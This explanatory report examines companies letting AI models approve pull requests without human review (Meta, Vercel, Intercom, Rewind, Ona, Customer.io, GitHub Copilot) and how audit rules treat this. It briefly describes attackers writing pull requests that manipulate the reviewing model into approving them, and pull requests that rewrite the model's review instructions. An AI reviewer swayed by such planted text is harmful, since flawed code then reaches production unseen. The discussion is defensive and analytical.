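A false alarm from a blocking check holds up a sound change, while one from an approving model only sends the change to a human reviewer, as the team used to do with every change. A missed flaw does more harm under model approval because nobody else is checking the change. With a blocking check, a colleague still has to approve the change to the invoice endpoint and might notice a flaw the check missed. If an approving model misses the flaw, it can reach the main branch when only the author has read the code, or perhaps nobody has if an agent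 wrote it.

The table uses the earlier example of a team with 1,000 pull requests, 10 of them vulnerable, and a model that flags 78% of the vulnerable changes and 8% of the sound ones.

| Pull requests | If the model can block | If the model can approve |
|---|---|---|
| 79 sound, flagged | The authors have to clear a false block | A person reviews them |
| 8 vulnerable, flagged | The authors have to deal with the finding | A person reviews them, and may still miss the flaw |
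| 911 sound, not flagged | A person reviews them | They merge without a human review |
| 2 vulnerable, not flagged | A person reviews them, and may catch the flaw | They merge without a human review |

For a blocking check, the 8% false-alarm rate meant that about nine in ten blocks were wrong. When the model approves changes instead, the same rate only reduces the number of reviews the team can skip, from 992 to 913.

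Suppose a review costs $25 of a colleague's time and people would catch 30% of the flaws the model misses (both numbers are invented). Skipping 913 reviews saves about $22,800. The model misses 2.2 flaws on average, of which people would have caught 0.66. If each flaw costs $20,000, the team loses $13,200, which is less than it saves, but at $200,000 per flaw it loses $132,000, which is far more. Companies that use model approval therefore keep it for changes they consider low-risk, and how they choose those changes matters a lot.

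### Meta's RADAR

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, May 2026) describes RADAR, a very large scheme that Meta runs. Over the previous year, pull requests per developer had risen by 51%, while the share of changes that people reviewed within 24 hours was falling. Meta attributes more than 80% of the growth in pull requests per developer to coding agents.

RADAR applies different rules depending on who or what wrote the change:

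| Source of the change | What makes it eligible | Risk-score cut-off | Does a model review each change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that makes a fixed, mechanical edit | Someone has approved the program | None | No |
| A program that uses a model to write the edits | Someone has vetted its configuration | Set by each organization within Meta | Yes |
| A coding agent following a saved set of instructions | 60 days without a production incident, and few reverts or human rejections | Safest 50% for trusted instructions, 20% for others | Yes |
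| A person | A suitable role and a place on an on-call rotation | Safest 5% by default | Yes |

A machine-learning model produces the risk score by predicting how likely a change is to cause a production incident (a failure in the live system). A cut-off at the 50th percentile admits the half of all changes with the lowest scores. RADAR also excludes open-source code, code that affects financial reporting, and anything that needs additional reviews.

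A language model then reads the change and checks whether each part fits a safe category, such as removing unused code, adding tests, or reorganizing code without changing what it does. It also looks for risk signals, including logic errors, exposed passwords, SQL injection and ways around authentication. To accept a change automatically, the model must report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10, put every part in a safe category, and find no risk signal. Adams and colleagues don't report how often the model is right when its confidence is 8.

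When a person's change passes, the author can merge it immediately and a colleague reviews it later. If the change also meets stricter criteria, RADAR waives the later review too. An agent's change merges after a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

The invoice endpoint adds new behavior, so it should go to a human reviewer. The change that moves the owner check out of `Invoice.find` and into each existing endpoint is more dangerous, because a model could easily classify it as a refactor that doesn't change behavior. That would be wrong if any endpoint were left out.

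RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, or 62%. The changes it merged were later reverted (undone) at one third the rate of other changes, and their production incident rate was one fiftieth that of other changes.

These ratios aren't a fair comparison of the model with human reviewers, because RADAR selects changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble. Meta's own example of the risk score shows how much selection can affect incident rates. The score flags the riskiest 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% of changes cause only 40% of the incidents, so their incident rate is less than a thirteenth of the flagged group's, before any language model has read the code. A fair test would send a random half of the changes that pass all of RADAR's checks to human reviewers.

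The denominator also makes RADAR's results look somewhat better than they are. The paper divides reverts and incidents by all the changes RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it didn't merge. Some of those may never have merged, and an unmerged change can't be reverted. If none of them merged, the ratios among merged changes would still be low, at about one half for reverts and one thirty-first for incidents.

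Domain experts examined every incident, and the paper appears to say that they found none a human reviewer would have caught. This bears more directly on what human review would have added, but the experts were judging in hindsight, and Meta doesn't say how many incidents there were.

Meta also relaxed a risk cut-off from the 25th to the 50th percentile, which lets more changes through. Adams and colleagues conclude that this increased automation without reducing safety. RADAR's approval rate afterwards was 60.31%, but they give no earlier rate, so the size of the increase is unknown. The revert and incident ratios cover the whole period, so they can't show whether the newly admitted changes were riskier.

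The paper reports that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. The figure presumably means that human-reviewed changes took several times as long. The time that changes spent in review or waiting for it fell by a more believable 35%.

### Vercel's trial

Vercel, a web hosting company, tried letting a model approve changes to a repository that contains its marketing site, sign-up flow and customer dashboards. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) reports that people had approved more than half of the repository's pull requests without leaving a comment.

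Vercel's model does much less than RADAR's. It reads the diff, title and description, and labels the change as high or low risk. It can't open other files. It should label changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure as high risk. Changes to styling, tests or documentation should get a low-risk label, as should features that are switched off. A low-risk label is enough for approval. Each assessment costs about five cents, compared with $1.19 for a Cloudflare review.

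The trial had three phases:

1. The model labelled every pull request, but the label appeared only as an informational check. Vercel spent about three weeks adjusting the instructions.
2. The model posted its label and reasons as a comment, and engineers could report mistakes.
3. Low-risk changes received automatic approval, while high-risk ones still needed a person.

Vercel decided in advance to stop the experiment if the revert rate rose above 5.1% (three times its usual 1.7%), if engineers had to roll back more than 7.2 deployments a week, or if the team turned against it. None of these happened. Of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review, none were reverted, compared with 2 of the 513 that people reviewed.

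This is encouraging, but two reverts are too few to show that skipping review is safer. If review made no difference, both would still have fallen in the reviewed group about 19% of the time. The changes also weren't assigned to the groups at random. The 513 make up 43% of the low-risk changes, which matches the share that Vercel says got voluntary reviews. Authors may have asked for a review when they were less sure of their code.

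The benefit was clearer for changes that people still had to review. Large, high-risk pull requests got their first review after 9 hours instead of 24.7. The share of reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%, though the high-risk label may have prompted reviewers to look for one. Still, the only rollback in the trial that involved an incident was of a change that the model had labelled high-risk and a person had approved.

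#### The other 8% of security changes

Vercel's model labelled 92% of security-related changes as high-risk. Several other rules cover some of the remaining 8%:

- Some file paths always require a human reviewer, whatever the model's label.
- A pull request with 100 or more changed files is always high-risk.
- First-time contributors and placeholder accounts never get automatic approval.

A small security change by a trusted employee gets past all three if it is in a file that nobody thought to protect. The author can still ask for a review, and Vercel monitors reverts and rollbacks, but monitoring starts after any flaw is live.

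The 92% also measures how well the model recognizes security as a subject, not how well it recognizes vulnerabilities. The invoice endpoint is a new feature whose author never thought about security. Vercel's model might label it high-risk because it involves billing, but the missing owner check wouldn't contribute to that label. Vercel requires the model to quote lines from the diff before it chooses a label, and a missing check has no line to quote. The model must also choose "low" if it finds no evidence of risk in the code.

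#### What reverts don't measure

Developers usually revert a change because something visibly broke. The invoice endpoint works normally for customers who open their own invoices, so developers may have no reason to revert it until somebody reports the flaw.

If 5 of Vercel's 671 unreviewed changes contained such a flaw, and each flaw had a 10% chance of being found and causing a revert during the trial, the chance of seeing no reverts would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The lack of reverts is therefore good evidence that the changes didn't break the site, but weak evidence that they were secure.

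Neither Meta nor Vercel reports testing its system on past changes known to have introduced vulnerabilities, or having a security engineer review a random sample of the changes the system approved.

### Intercom and other companies

Intercom, which makes customer-service software, reports that a model approves over 19% of its pull requests without a human reviewer. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* describes separate agents that check the description, the logic, the safety of the change and whether the code does what its author says. The system won't approve large changes, and any engineer can request a human review.

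The best-known figures from that post compare revert rates by who wrote the code, not by who approved it. Developers reverted 0.53% of AI-written backend code, compared with 5.39% of backend code written by people. On the frontend, the rates were 0.22% and 2.00%. Intercom presents these figures as evidence for its approval pipeline, but agents drive over 93% of its pull requests, so people must still approve most of the agents' work. People may also write the harder changes.

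Intercom's evidence on model approval specifically comes from a pilot of just over 100 pull requests, none of which were reverted. At a revert rate of 0.53%, a sample of 100 would contain no reverts about 59% of the time, so the pilot was too small to reliably detect an increase. In the first four weeks of a wider rollout, a model wrote, reviewed and approved 497 pull requests that reached production. Intercom gives no separate revert rate for them.

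Rewind, a backup company, separates the model's judgment from the decision to approve. As North explains in *Review is the bottleneck now* (2026), more than a dozen specialist AI reviewers report findings, and an ordinary program applies fixed rules to them. A person must always approve changes to authentication, permissions, secrets, encryption or the rules about who can approve. One specialist looks for leaks between customers, so this scheme is better suited than most to catching the invoice flaw. The system approved about 40% of pull requests. When people also reviewed those changes, they agreed about 99% of the time. The data covers only two weeks, including a test week when the system's verdicts had no effect, and many of the changes were one-line updates to internal libraries.

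At Ona, which sells a platform for coding agents, a change must meet six criteria before the model can approve it. Stark (2026), in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*, lists them:

- fewer than 1,000 changed lines
- no changes to the formats that services use to exchange data
- no database migrations
- no changes to infrastructure or CI
- no changes to authentication or authorization logic
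- no changes to audit logging or monitoring

The invoice endpoint could meet all six criteria because its flaw is a missing owner check, so there is no authorization logic to change. A filter that looks for changes to security code will flag an edit to an existing owner check, but not the absence of one. The criteria don't help here, though the model also reviews the code and can send it to a person, so it might still catch the flaw.

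Customer.io, a marketing software company, rates each change by its complexity, then by how sensitive the code is, and only then by the quality of its tests. In *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, Bates explains that good tests make a complex change safer but don't make it less complex. In one case where the code had passed its tests, the model detected that a background job would send customers' names and email addresses to an outside service, because the job's data object contained a full user record.

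The table compares the six schemes.

| Company | Share approved by the model | Reported safety result |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 60% of eligible changes | Reverts at one third and incidents at one fiftieth of the rate for other changes |
| Vercel | 58% of pull requests in one repository | 0 reverts in 671 |
| Intercom | Over 19% | 0 reverts in a pilot of just over 100 |
| Rewind | About 40% | No reverts or incidents in about two weeks |
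| Ona | Not reported | None reported; the results are about speed |
| Customer.io | Over 60% | No production incidents in over 500 approvals |

All of these companies wrote their own accounts, and several sell tools for developers. A company whose model had approved a serious vulnerability would be less likely to publish a post about it. None of the companies reports how many known vulnerabilities its system would approve.

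The gains in speed are more convincing because they are large and easy to measure. At Ona, the median wait for a first approval fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to 3.8 minutes. At Customer.io, changes the model approved merged in a median of 33 minutes, compared with 3.5 hours for pull requests before the system existed, though the earlier group included difficult ones.

### Copilot's approvals on GitHub

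A company no longer has to build such a system itself. In September 2026, GitHub released a public preview that lets administrators count Copilot's approval toward a repository's required approvals.

Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. The assessment alone doesn't affect the merge, so a team can compare it with human reviewers' decisions before letting Copilot approve anything.

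An enterprise can forbid Copilot from approving changes everywhere or leave the decision to its organizations, which can leave it to individual repositories. Repository administrators can also choose which file paths Copilot may approve. The billing company could allow approvals for its help pages but not for the `billing` folder. It should also exclude shared files, such as the one that contains `Invoice.find`.

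If a repository requires only one approval, Copilot can give it and nobody has to read the change, but if it requires two, a person still has to give the other. A team can also protect particular files with a separate rule, introduced in GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026). For example, it can require the security team to review every change to authentication files twice.

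Teams can give Copilot written instructions in files such as `REVIEW.md`. GitHub says that Copilot reads these from the branch under review, which lets developers test new instructions before merging them. However, a pull request can also change the standards by which Copilot judges it. This matters more once Copilot can approve pull requests, so administrators should not let it approve changes to those files. Rewind has a similar rule for its policy file.

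### Whether model review can replace human inspection

Monperrus (2026) makes the general case for these schemes in *The End of Code Review*. He argues that agents can now serve every purpose of code review, which he lists as finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping a team aware of changes. Developers at large organizations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours reviewing code. As models find more defects, fewer are left that only a person would catch, but human review takes as much time as before. Monperrus thinks that for routine changes, it is already not worth that time.

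He also argues that the usual compromise of having agents write code and people review it doesn't work. Agents produce more code than people can read carefully, and their mistakes look plausible, so reviewers approve changes because the tests pass. Most approvals at Vercel came without a comment, which partly supports his argument. But a missing comment doesn't prove that a review was useless, since a careful reviewer also has nothing to say about a sound change, and programmers may write more carefully when they expect a colleague to read their work.

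Monperrus answers several objections:

| Objection | His answer | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Models miss defects and approve anyway | Use several different models, and train them to say when they are unsure | It helps with random errors, but different models often make the same mistake |
| A model may overlook the kind of flaw it tends to write | Use specialized security models for approval | Plausible, though a specialized model also needs to know who may see what |
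| Judging a system's design takes a person | Review the design separately, before anyone writes the code | Reasonable for large changes, but small ones rarely have a design document |
| Somebody has to be accountable | Keep people for high-risk changes and regulated code | This depends on recognizing those changes |

An attacker can also write a pull request that manipulates the reviewing model into approving it, and Monperrus concedes that no defense fully solves this.

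Some of his evidence is weaker than his conclusion. He describes agents' reviews as deterministic, but PRGuard's verdicts sometimes changed between two runs on the same code. He also relies heavily on tests in which agents repair already reported bugs, which is a different task from finding an unreported flaw such as a missing owner check. In the benchmark of Firefox, OpenSSL and similar projects, even the best model missed about a fifth of the vulnerabilities.

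The disagreement is smaller than his title suggests. Monperrus would still have people review security-critical code in regulated systems, long-lasting design decisions, and changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen. The invoice endpoint belongs in the last group, because the diff doesn't show who may read an invoice. Somebody has to notice this before the change merges, and a model that doesn't know about the requirement may not realize that anything is missing.

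The most important question is how many flaws a human reviewer would catch that the model misses. If reviewers would catch almost none, requiring human review of routine changes wastes time. The colleague who approved the invoice endpoint didn't catch its flaw, and a person also approved the change behind Vercel's one incident. But none of these companies has measured how many missed flaws reviewers catch, and the answer probably differs between a styling change and a change to customer records.

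### What audit rules require

Many software companies must show an auditor that they control changes to their systems. Vercel argues that compliance frameworks require a well-defined process, which doesn't have to include manual review by a colleague. This is largely right for SOC 2, the audit that business customers often request from software suppliers, but incomplete for systems that handle payment cards.

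**SOC 2** audits use the *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) from AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. Under criterion CC8.1, a company authorizes, documents, tests and approves changes to meet its objectives. The explanatory points below it call for a process to approve changes before implementation, but don't require a person to read the code. Under CC6.3, companies should also consider segregation of duties when they grant access, which generally means not letting one person control every step of a sensitive process. Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* lists a later edition with explanatory points revised in 2022.

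This leaves much to the judgment of the company and its auditor. If the company's policy requires a second engineer to review every change, letting a model approve changes instead violates it, even though the criteria might allow it. The company would have to change the policy first.

Rewind and Ona both keep a person involved and connect this to SOC 2. At Rewind, a person must merge any change a bot wrote, and North cites "CC8.1.2" for this separation of duties. AICPA's 2020 text has no criterion with that number, and nothing under CC8.1 specifies who must merge a change. The rule is sensible, but it seems to be Rewind's interpretation of the criteria.

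At Ona, a person merges every change, and the company treats the merge as the approval that an auditor can trace. Stark says engineers now merge immediately because they are still thinking about the change, which suggests that authors often merge their own changes. In that case, the record contains a person's name, but no second person has looked at the code.

Intercom says that before expanding its scheme, it worked with its auditor, Schellman, to confirm that the process and its records meet SOC 2 and several other frameworks, but it doesn't publish the auditor's conclusions. An audit would examine whether the company followed its process, so the invoice endpoint could have a complete record of tests, review and approval and still expose every customer's bills.

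The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) requires companies to review their own software for vulnerabilities before release, and explicitly allows the review to be automated (requirement 6.2.3). If people do the review, the reviewer can't be the author, and a manager who is neither the author nor the reviewer must approve the result (requirement 6.2.3.1). These conditions therefore don't apply to a company that reviews its code only with a model.

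Letting the model approve changes doesn't avoid the rules on releasing them. Requirement 6.5.1 requires documented approval by "authorized parties", who, according to the accompanying guidance, should be individuals with the authority and knowledge to understand the change. Requirement 6.5.4 separates roles so that only reviewed and approved changes go live. According to its guidance, this separation means two people would have to collude to hide something.

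The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles*, which are guidance rather than requirements, apply this reasoning to AI. They advise against letting an AI system give management-level approval, because it can't accept responsibility, and against automating the whole path from writing code to deploying it without a person involved. Intercom's 497 fully autonomous changes would go against that advice if they affected card payments, though Intercom doesn't name the payment-card standard among its frameworks.

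The guidance does allow a model to provide input to an approval decision and to act once a person has made it. The person can approve anything from a single action to a whole class of actions. The council's example is installing software patches. A payment company might argue that a manager could approve a narrow class of changes in advance, such as edits to help text, and let a model decide which pull requests belong to it. It's unclear from the standard whether an assessor would accept this for application code.

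| Rule | What it asks for | Whether a model's approval is enough |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, CC8.1 | An approval process for changes | Possibly, if the company's own policy allows it and the auditor agrees |
| Payment-card standard, 6.2.3 | A security review before release | Yes, for the review |
| Payment-card standard, 6.5.1 | Documented approval by authorized parties | Doubtful, since the guidance describes individuals |
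| Payment-card guidance on AI | A responsible person, and no management approval by AI | No, but a model can inform the decision |

**Financial reporting.** The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) requires listed companies to maintain controls over their financial reporting. Meta keeps code that falls under those controls out of RADAR, whether a person or a bot wrote it. Adams and colleagues say the exclusions for human-written changes protect areas where constraints require human judgment. Meta's policy doesn't establish that the law forbids model approval, but it is a useful precedent for the billing company. If the company's invoices feed into a listed company's accounts, a person would have to approve any change to the invoice endpoint under Meta's rule, however small the change and however high the model's confidence.
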